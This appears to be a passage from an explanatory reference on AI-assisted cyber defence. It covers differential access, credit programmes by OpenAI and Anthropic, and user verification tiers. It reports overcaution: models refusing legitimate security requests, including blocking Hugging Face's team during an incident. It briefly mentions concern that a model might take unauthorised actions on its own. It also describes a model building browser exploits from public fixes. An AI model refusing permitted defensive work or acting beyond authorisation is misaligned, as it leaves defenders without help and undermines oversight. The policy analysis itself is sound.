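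Repairing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found and chosen to use it, which is not true of most flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite data from the security firm VulnCheck, which by the end of 2025 had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. Attackers can also get in without exploiting a flaw. In Verizon's 2025 report, 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, 22% with misused credentials and 16% with phishing. If zero-days become scarce, criminals may simply switch to buying working passwords.

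Pesoli and colleagues note that a vulnerability that went unpatched in public code for twenty years was not necessarily unknown during that time. Intelligence agencies and private exploit sellers have searched the same code for decades and rarely publish what they find. Fixing a flaw they already know about is still useful, but defenders never had a head start on it.

Other figures support early repair. VulnCheck found 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025, and attackers had used almost 29% of them on or before the day of publication. Users had no public warning in those cases, so protecting them required someone to find the flaw before attackers did. The 1% figure also comes from a period when good exploits were scarce, and in 2024 one buyer offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. If AI makes exploits much cheaper, attackers may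 use a larger share of the flaws that exist.

So repairing flaws early probably prevents attacks through only a small minority of them. Defenders cannot reliably tell in advance which ones, which is a reason to start with software that many people depend on.

### Differential access

A developer that accepts this reasoning still has to decide who gets access first. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025) set out a method ten months before Project Glasswing began. It describes three approaches to "differential access", which means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers.

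| Approach | Suitable capabilities | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower risk | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Attackers can use the model too |
| Manage Access | Medium risk, and some higher | Different tiers of users, with different safeguards | Checks are complicated and may delay legitimate users |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk | A few closely vetted defenders | Most defenders go without |

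Promote Access can include publishing a model's weights, giving early access, or offering financial incentives, and usage credits fit most naturally among the incentives. Under Manage Access, a maker of a major operating system might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A security start-up might be able to use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the model with its usual safeguards. Deny by Default is for capabilities that could, for example, give a poorly funded criminal group the skills of a state. A developer might then run security tests for other organisations without letting them use the model directly.

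To choose among the approaches, the developer first assesses what the model can do. Ee and colleagues suggest using AISI's scale, which runs from 0, for no cyber skill, to 6, for the skills of a well-resourced state. The model's highest score in any area determines its restrictions, so a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another should face the restrictions suited to a 5. The developer then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who can help meet it. It considers how securely and competently each defender could use the model, and how much damage would follow if the defender's own systems failed. More capable models should go to more mature defenders, but technical controls can make it safe to include less mature ones.

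The choice also depends on what attackers can already get. Ee and colleagues suggest that a developer may prefer Promote Access if open-weight models match its own, because restrictions would then keep out defenders more than attackers. By that reasoning, the August results for GLM-5.3 support wide access for finding flaws and more caution about building exploits. The two are hard to separate in practice, since defenders often need an exploit to show that a flaw matters.

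Defenders get priority under all three approaches because no restriction can keep a capability from determined attackers for ever. Attackers can use an open-weight model just behind the frontier, steal a better one or, if they work for a state, build their own. A developer that shut out every defender would leave them unprepared for such attackers, a danger that Ee and colleagues call an "offensive overhang". Even the strictest approach therefore tries to include a few defenders whose work protects many others.

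### Whether selected access leaks

Organisations with access to a restricted model become attractive targets. At least one group has already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security.

Stolen access is usually less damaging than a stolen model. When the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can cut off an intruder once it notices them, but it can't do this if someone has copied the weights. AISI likewise says that when developers publish weights deliberately, people can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

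A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was weak at exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests on the public models, so the copied answers would contain few examples of such attacks. If so, limiting the unfiltered model to selected users has slowed the spread of the most dangerous skills.

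But rivals can develop those skills without a leak. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved its cyber abilities with further training on longer and more varied tasks. Rivals' own progress probably limits the head start more than leaks from vetted organisations do.

That could change as access widens. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, and it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools eventually. A developer can check 200 organisations quite closely, but among hundreds of thousands, some will have poor security and a few may be attackers whose applications look legitimate.

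### Whether the subsidy reaches defenders who need it

The case for subsidy is weaker than the case for early access. Ee and colleagues write that attackers often target water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities, which may be unable to afford even basic security tools. These organisations would benefit from help with the cost, but they are the least likely to pass a test of maturity. Several Glasswing partners, by contrast, could have paid the list price.

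Helping a rich company can also protect poorer organisations, since a hospital without access to a restricted model still benefits when the maker of its operating system repairs a flaw. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. On this view, the developer should subsidise whoever can protect the most users. But it would get more protection for its money by reserving the credits for those who could not pay and letting large companies use the model at their own expense.

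Cheap open-weight models weaken the case further. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November test by the security firm A Security on purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted vulnerabilities in each run, at 81 cents per confirmed finding. The closed models tested, none of them Anthropic's, cost $9.54 to $31.85 per finding. These figures omit part of the cost of a full scan, but they suggest that a small team can now search for many ordinary flaws without credits.

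Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Credits make the most difference when a defender needs the newest model, cannot afford it and has people who can act on the results. Small open-source projects often meet the first two conditions but lack the people.

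### A race between discovery and repair

A simple model shows how much a head start could achieve. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

Suppose defenders search for a particular flaw and find it at a constant rate *d* per month. Attackers get a comparable capability after a head start of *T* months and then find the flaw at rate *a*. Once defenders find the flaw, repair takes *R* months, including the time for users to install the fix. As long as *R* is no longer than *T*, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the repair is complete is

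e^(−d(T−R)) × a/(a+d).

The first part is the chance that defenders do not find the flaw in the first T − R months, which would leave them time to finish the repair within the head start. If they miss that deadline, the two sides are in an ordinary race, which attackers win with probability a/(a+d).

If both rates are 0.2 a month, each side needs five months on average. With a six-month head start and a repair that takes one month, defenders have five useful months, and the chance that attackers win is e^(−1) × 0.5, or about 18%. If repair takes four months, defenders have only two useful months, and the chance rises to e^(−0.4) × 0.5, or about 34%.

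The table also includes results without a head start. When repair takes longer than the head start, the formula becomes 1 − e^(−a(R−T)) × d/(a+d).

| Time to repair | Attackers win, six-month head start | Attackers win, no head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 59% |
| 2 months | 22% | 66% |
| 4 months | 34% | 78% |
| 6 months | 50% | 85% |

Each month defenders spend on repairs uses up a month of their head start. Cutting repair time from four months to one helps as much as extending the head start from six months to nine, and a developer usually has more influence over repair time than over its rivals' progress. Even when repairs are slow, defenders do much better with a head start than without one.

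Faster discovery helps too, if the people who make repairs can keep up. Doubling the defenders' rate to 0.4 while repair still takes four months reduces the attackers' chance from 34% to 15%. But if the extra reports create a queue and repair takes six months, the chance goes back up to 33%, almost what it was before the defenders' rate doubled.

Several of the assumptions could fail. Attackers may already know the flaw, or they may have access through a leak. They are unlikely to keep finding flaws at a constant rate as models improve. They may also find a flaw and never use it, in which case the estimated harm is too high.

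A head start also helps defenders more with flaws that are easy to find than with hard ones. If both sides use similar models, both will find an obvious flaw at a high rate. When that rate is 1 a month and repair takes one month, attackers facing defenders with a head start win less than 1% of the time. At a rate of 0.05 a month, they win 39% of the time, although each side then needs 20 months on average to find the flaw.

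The model also treats repair as a single event, although a fix often becomes public before most users have it. To test what an attacker could do in between, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since that version's release. GLM-5.3 identified the security fixes, worked out the flaws they corrected, and built attacks that could read a file from a user's computer when the user opened a web page.

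The attacks worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October 2026, and each took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the cost at about $1,000 per version. A similar attempt on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Publishing a fix can therefore let attackers discover flaws every day or two instead of once every several months. Firefox users were exposed until they received the update, however long a head start Mozilla had.

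### Repair as the limit

Pesoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from costs. They use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving, prioritising and fixing flaws, and they divide the cost of a search into five parts:

total cost = generating reports + checking them + proving their impact + preparing fixes + maintainers' work.

AI has made flaws much easier to find. The remaining steps still take skilled people's time, so the bottleneck shifts to repair.

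Pesoli and colleagues' best example is a two-week search of Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that checking a report takes between half an hour and two hours, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. If running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, which is also an assumption, the search would cost $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Checking could therefore cost more than searching, even without including the cost of preparing patches.

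Usage credits pay for finding vulnerabilities and for some of the later work, because models can write test cases and patches. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for patches. But someone still has to review each patch, since a security fix can change how other parts of a program behave. Pesoli and colleagues note that a maintainer can review one such fix by hand but would struggle to understand a hundred.

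They recommend that whoever pays for a search for vulnerabilities also pay to check the results and prepare fixes before contacting maintainers. They would judge a programme by how many fixes maintainers accept for each hour they spend on it. Anthropic agreed with much of this diagnosis in June, when it described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. It said it would steadily shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them and getting the patches to users.

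Deploying a fix is the last step and may be the slowest. A September post on the programming blog jyn.dev argues that deploying fixes is now harder than writing them, because engineers may have to visit critical systems in person or update them in stages to avoid an outage. Credits for running a model do little to speed up either task.

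## Credits for cyber defenders

Between February and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced six programmes that offer credits to people who defend computer systems. The programmes total almost $1.2 billion, of which $1 billion is from OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders.

| Programme (2026) | Sum | Intended recipients | Selection | Permitted work | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
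| OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, February | $10 million in credits | Teams that secure open-source software and critical infrastructure | Application, with a record of finding and fixing flaws | Defensive security work | Four recipients, without sums |
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing, April | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in cash | Makers of widely used software, and later infrastructure providers | Anthropic chooses, and sets security requirements | Finding and fixing flaws with a restricted model | Flaws found, but no credits spent |
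| Anthropic's programme for state and local governments, June | Up to $15 million in credits | US state, local, tribal and territorial governments | Application, for up to $100,000 each for smaller governments | Finding and fixing flaws with public models | One example of results |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help open-source maintainers | A few large pilot grants first | Patching, automation and safer designs | None |
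| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | $1 billion in subsidised access and support | Utilities, local governments, community banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | Defenders apply, with priority for essential services | Reviewing code, investigating suspicious activity, testing fixes | None |
| OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, December | Up to $25 million in credits | Cloud customers that provide essential services | Eligible customers get up to $50,000 each | Cyber defence with OpenAI's models | Too recent |

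### From software companies to water utilities

OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program, the oldest of the six, began in 2023 with $1 million. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced $10 million in API credits for teams with "a proven track record" of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Two months later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on securing the third-party code that programs depend on. Calif and Trail of Bits combine frontier models with expert vulnerability researchers. OpenAI did not say how much any of them received.

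The April announcement also lists 17 companies, including Bank of America, Cisco and Nvidia, that had signed up to OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. The programme lets members use more capable or less restricted models. OpenAI does not say that any of the 17 received credits, and most would hardly need them.

Anthropic started with companies of the same kind, but gave them credits as well as permission. It named twelve launch participants in Project Glasswing: itself, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name, all of which build or maintain critical software. Participants could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and carry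 out penetration tests (simulated attacks that show how someone could break in).

If these 50 or so organisations had shared the $100 million equally, each would have had about $2 million in credits. The expansion in June added about 150 more organisations. Anthropic mentioned no new credits then, so an equal share of the original sum would have fallen to about $500,000.

The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. But many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code a lot of organisations rely on. A firm that writes control software for hundreds of water plants fits that description much better than one town's water utility.

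Also in June, Anthropic opened a separate programme for US state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $15 million in credits. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000, and there may be extra places for large bodies such as port and transit authorities. The full $15 million would pay for 150 grants of $100,000. California and Texas were among the first to join.

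The credits work on public models such as Claude Opus 4.8, so a government that wins them still isn't allowed to use Mythos. This may matter less than it seems, because a local government that has never scanned its software with AI probably has plenty of flaws that a public model can find. At Opus 4.8's list price, the 2-million-token run described earlier costs $15, so $100,000 pays for more than 6,600 such runs.

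The Defender Advantage Fund, which Anthropic announced in August, is for organisations that help open-source maintainers. Its $35 million in credits will go to three kinds of work:

- patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects
- automating scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy
- trying designs that make software resistant to whole classes of attack.

The emphasis on patching fits the shortage that Anthropic described in June. TNW (2026) likewise wrote that the money "points at the real bottleneck". But credits cannot pay staff, so the fund depends on its recipients already employing people who can review and release a patch.

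OpenAI's move towards small defenders began after attacks on US water systems, when it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, Daybreak is OpenAI's service for verified defenders, which it launched in May and divided into tiers in August. The money goes first to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and others with few security resources. OpenAI started in the US and said it would extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

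In the latest offer, on 1 December, OpenAI (2026) and AWS made up to $25 million in credits available to AWS customers that provide essential services, with up to $50,000 for each. The full amount would let 500 customers receive the maximum. OpenAI does not say whether the $25 million counts towards the $1 billion.

Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners largely because so many people depend on their software, whereas OpenAI gives priority to defenders that are short of money and staff. OpenAI's approach does more to help organisations that would otherwise go without, but it also gives most of the credits to those that will find it hardest to use them.

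### Why a small team may be unable to use a credit

Suppose a rural water utility receives $50,000 in credits. Before the credits can protect anyone, somebody has to get the account approved, decide which systems to examine and connect the model to them safely. Once the model has listed possible flaws, somebody has to check which are real, rank them by the damage they could do, find or write a fix for each one, test it and install it.

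Rural water utilities usually employ no security experts and run ageing, insecure equipment on very tight budgets, according to *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026). Local governments are somewhat better off, but in a 2024 survey cited in StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports public bodies, told StateScoop that a city or county office may have a single IT or security employee, who also handles many day-to-day tasks.

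Just checking the reports, before repairing anything, could overwhelm that employee. If each report takes half an hour to two hours to check, as Pesoli and colleagues assumed, 100 reports would take 50 to 200 hours, or about one to five weeks of full-time work.

A well-staffed team can get much more from the same money. One government ministry set up an internal team in 2025 to make its systems more secure, and Anthropic reports that the team used Claude to assess 466 million lines of code in 20 hours, with about 50 agents running in parallel. If a line averages ten tokens, which is only a guess, reading all the code once at Claude Opus 5's list price would cost about $23,000. The true cost could be quite different, because agents reread some code and skip other parts. But a $100,000 grant is evidently enough to search a great deal of software, and small governments are likely to run out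 of staff time well before they run out of credits.

A utility cannot fix some flaws itself. It usually buys its control systems from a manufacturer, so it may have no source code to scan and no right to fix the flaws it finds. It can check its own settings, passwords and network connections, and report anything else to the manufacturer. This is a good argument for including vendors, as Anthropic did in June, even if they are richer than the utilities they supply.

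Installing a repair can be difficult too. Hitachi, which makes control systems for railways and energy companies, says infrastructure operators find it hard to shut a system down to install a patch because they cannot tolerate long downtime. A water treatment plant, for example, can't restart its computers overnight as easily as an office can, because it has to keep supplying water.

Open-source maintainers can read the code and write the patch, but they receive more reports than they can handle. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after a flood of AI-generated submissions, according to Help Net Security's *Big tech companies step in to support the open source security ecosystem* (2026). Giving outsiders more credits to scan the code would have made this worse.

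Cash is more useful to these maintainers. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money goes to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which also shared Anthropic's $2.5 million donation in April. The two sums may overlap. The grants can pay for people to help maintainers sort through reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, warned that "grant funding alone" would not solve the problem, but said OpenSSF has the resources to help overworked maintainers process the reports they receive.

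### Training, pilots and services run by partners

Both companies have responded by offering human support along with the credits. Anthropic's programme for state and local governments includes weekly training and help from its technical experts, and participants go through it in groups with their counterparts elsewhere. StateScoop reports Anthropic's claim that one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. That is weak evidence of how a small county would do, since it may not have a security team.

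OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), part of the Center for Internet Security. MS-ISAC warns thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, about threats and helps them respond to attacks. The pilot gives a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, guided training and hands-on help. They learn to check and rank the model's findings and to coordinate repairs. OpenAI has not said how large this group is, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026).

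MS-ISAC already knows these organisations, so it is a sensible way to reach them. It also lost federal support in 2025, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, ended its cooperative agreement with the Center for Internet Security. StateScoop reports that the agency now relies on grants, free tools and direct assistance. OpenAI's credits give MS-ISAC's members a new tool but do not replace the lost funding.

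A small organisation does not need to run a model itself if a security company runs it as part of a service. When OpenAI announced the $1 billion, its partners announced more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak's models. Anthropic is putting Claude Mythos 5 into its partners' security tools. A customer of such a tool might receive a suggested patch or an alert, but cannot instruct the model directly. Anthropic argues that this greatly reduces the risk of misuse, because a malicious customer cannot steer the model towards writing an exploit.

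These services make up for a utility's lack of permission as well as its lack of skill, because the partner needs approval to run the restricted model and the utility only receives the results. Somebody still has to install the patch, and the utility may have to pay for the service. OpenAI describes its partners' products as tools for "enterprise defenders", a term that doesn't seem to describe a rural water district.

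In October, Anthropic went further with its Cyber Mission, which includes a programme that provides frontier models, threat research and on-site engineers for critical infrastructure. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Eleven companies joined as partners, including the consultancies Accenture and Deloitte and the industrial security specialists Dragos and Nozomi Networks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (2026). Anthropic said it had offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states, though this doesn't show how many use them. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn which methods work.

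The Cyber Mission also offers open-source projects free, regular scans. Each report contains a demonstration of the flaw, an explanation and possible patches. CyberScoop explains that some projects had asked Anthropic for everything its model had found, including unreviewed findings. Projects that sign up get their reports sooner, but their maintainers have to catch any mistakes. Unlike cURL's maintainer, they chose to receive this extra work.

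Other programmes for small utilities do not offer credits. The Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association and the volunteer hackers of DEF CON Franklin launched in August, pays security firms to provide rural utilities with free monitoring and advice. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that by late November the center was helping utilities in 26 states and more than 100 water systems had contacted it. In Texas, the US government is running Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that tests security and AI tools from Microsoft, Dragos and others. SC Media's *New water sector cybersecurity program launches in Texas* reports that utilities pay nothing to take part.

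Both programmes offer utilities a finished service instead of credits to spend. For an organisation without security staff, the service is probably more useful, even if its dollar value is much smaller.

### How much defenders have used

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many credits defenders have used under any of the six programmes. For Glasswing, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities its partners had fixed. It has since published counts of flaws found, but these do not show how much of the $100 million in credits partners used. In October, Anthropic merged the project into its wider verification programme, and existing members kept their access.

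The Defender Advantage Fund is even harder to track. Anthropic said on 21 August that it would give details of the first recipients "in the coming weeks", but more than three months later it had apparently named none.

The lack of figures is more noticeable because the $1 billion has a deadline. OpenAI wants defenders to use the whole sum within six months of 3 September 2026, or by early March 2027. At a steady rate, they would use about $167 million a month and reach half the total by early December.

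It is not entirely clear what the $1 billion includes. OpenAI describes it in one place as covering subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access alone. Help Net Security interprets it as credit for OpenAI's own products. "Subsidised" could also mean discounted, in which case some recipients would have to pay part of the price. These details affect how much a utility receives, and without them it will be hard to judge any future claim that defenders have used the full amount.

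The $1 billion target looks ambitious for the defenders OpenAI wants to reach. If each received $50,000, the maximum per customer under the AWS offer, it would take 20,000 recipients to use the full amount. When OpenAI announced the commitment, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including security companies and law enforcement agencies. A meeting of utilities that week drew participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia, who together serve more than half the US population, though Help Net Security notes that this figure only measures attendance.

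Large organisations could use the money faster. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. At $8 per million tokens, the list price for input to Claude Fable 5.2, that would cost $2.4 million. This is a very rough estimate, because OpenAI's prices may differ, output costs more than input, and stored text costs much less. It would still take about 70 users on NATO's scale to use $167 million a month. OpenAI does not say who paid for NATO's use, and NATO is not a defender with limited resources.

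Most of the other users OpenAI describes are national or international agencies with expert staff. CERT Polska, Poland's cyber incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. Its researchers directed the search, tested the findings on real systems and arranged disclosure with the manufacturer, which released fixes. The EU's cyber agency, ENISA, took part in a review that used models from OpenAI and others to check 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. OpenAI has also offered Daybreak to Ukraine, whose incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025.

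These results are encouraging, particularly the 95%, because false reports take up much of maintainers' time. But they come from teams that already had the skills to direct a search and check the results. OpenAI has published much less about water utilities. It says the teams it helped after the water attacks reviewed code and system settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the water kept running. It gives no figures for utilities, flaws or credits.

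The credits from OpenAI and AWS expire on 31 March 2027. A utility that applied on the first day has four months to get approval, train someone, run the scans and check the results, and small organisations that apply late will have even less time.

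## How developers verify users and withdraw permission

A utility that has won credits still needs the developer's permission for dual-use security work, and developers decide whether to grant it partly by checking who is asking. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, it gave the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could lead to a patch or an attack. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered honest work.

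### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access until October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers in detail.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permitted work** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, building exploits and other attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
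| **Who can apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| **Main evidence** | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of testing experience or credentials, background checks, company-controlled devices | The same security controls and more, authority to test such systems, a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| **Users** | No default limit, but an individual's approval covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
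| **Target review time** | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None, and the US government takes part |

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, so vetted individuals, not just vetted organisations, can now run it. The tiers differ in which requests the safeguards let through. Some activities, including extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, remain off limits to everyone. Anthropic keeps records of members' use by default to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt.

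### Three applicants

A bug bounty hunter looks for flaws in companies' software in return for rewards. To apply for Defense Access, the hunter needs a passport or other government photo ID and may also need to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If approved, the hunter can use Claude to confirm that a suspected flaw is real, as long as they work independently and follow the bounty programme's rules.

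Building exploits requires Red Team Access, which an individual cannot get however good their record is. A bug hunter may therefore be unable to provide a full working exploit when the organisation whose system they are testing wants one as proof. Setting up a company might help, because Anthropic accepts a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, as evidence for a testing firm if the credit is in the firm's own name. But the company would also need background checks, devices under its control and limits on outgoing network traffic, and even then Anthropic does not guarantee approval.

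The second applicant is a firm of five people who break into clients' networks at the clients' request. It has no CVE credit and no formal accreditation, so it has to show four other things:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

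A firm founded six months ago by excellent testers would fail the first of these. The five-person firm passes and may receive Defense Access while Anthropic considers the rest of its application.

Red Team Access alone would not let the firm work on clients' systems, because each tier covers only the member's own systems unless Anthropic approves more. The firm has to apply separately to serve clients, which takes about another week. If it applies only after getting Red Team Access, and Anthropic meets both target times, the whole process takes about three weeks. A firm that starts on clients' systems without the second approval breaks the programme's terms and can lose its membership.

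The third applicant is a grid operator's own test team, which wants to find out whether an attacker could cut off the power. Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access, so running a power grid does not qualify the operator for Specialized Access. The team must show that it is authorized to attack these systems and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. It also needs single sign-on and centrally managed devices with protection against malware.

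Anthropic reviews every application of this kind "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no deadline. It does not explain what the government checks or whether the government can veto an applicant. A European grid operator might well want to know this before telling an American company which of its own systems it plans to attack. If the operator gets approval, every administrator on its account counts towards the limit of 25 users, and the whole team loses access while it is over the limit.

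These requirements favour established organisations with paperwork. That is reasonable for research on attacks on power grids, where a mistake could harm many people, but it is harder on independent researchers, who may have the skill to build an exploit but no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic says it expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

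### OpenAI's Blue and Red

OpenAI introduced two levels in August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general-purpose models for defensive work such as malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows a large gap between the two levels at launch. OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new Red model, completed 95.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

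Blue made so little difference because it removed only the automatic filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI had to train another model to change that. The test covered only the kind of request that Red is meant for, so it doesn't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence.

The levels now depend on the model too, as OpenAI sets out in its help pages.

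| OpenAI model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
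| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few may hold Red as an exception. Blue does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2, but individuals cannot apply for its more permissive tiers either.

An organisation starts with an intake form, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The identity-checking company Persona confirms that the business is genuine, and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable and for which level. Red requires single sign-on, and GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. The help pages give neither a target review time nor a list of accepted certificates like Anthropic's. As at Anthropic, a purchase does not guarantee access.

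Both companies put a lot of weight on account security. A criminal who steals an approved account gets its permissions without passing any checks. Individuals in Daybreak must have a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require even Defense Access members to use sign-in methods that resist phishing.

The companies have also become more cautious as their models have improved. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, and the company limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI was worried about malicious users and about the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. Identity checks do not address the second risk, so OpenAI advises Daybreak members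 to run their agents in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed before they happen.

### Access to the results only

Suppliers that run a restricted model for customers, like the security companies described earlier, need Anthropic's approval. Anthropic allows two arrangements. In a managed service, the supplier's staff use Claude, review its output and give the customer the finished work. In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, the customer uses a tool that runs Claude in the background.

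A hospital that buys a constrained product to scan its software can install or ignore the patches the product offers, but it never sees Claude's unedited answers. Anthropic therefore has to vet only the supplier, not every hospital that buys the product. Anthropic approves each product separately and requires a company officer to sign off. So far it accepts constrained products only for Defense Access, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

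OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members to share their access with customers, but it has a separate programme that lets approved partners build its cyber models into security products and managed services.

A hospital with output-only access receives finished patches but can't question the model about a doubtful one, so it has to trust its supplier. This access is of little use to researchers who want to know what the model could do if misused, because a finished patch reveals hardly anything about that. Output-only access can therefore protect many more organisations without letting more people study the model.

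Permission for security work does not extend to other fields. Anthropic's biology safeguards stay in place in every tier, so joining the cyber programme would not help a vaccine researcher whose legitimate questions trigger them.

### When safeguards block the victim

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates on leading models. The best-known example came a month earlier, when commercial models blocked requests from Hugging Face's security team as it investigated an attack on the company.

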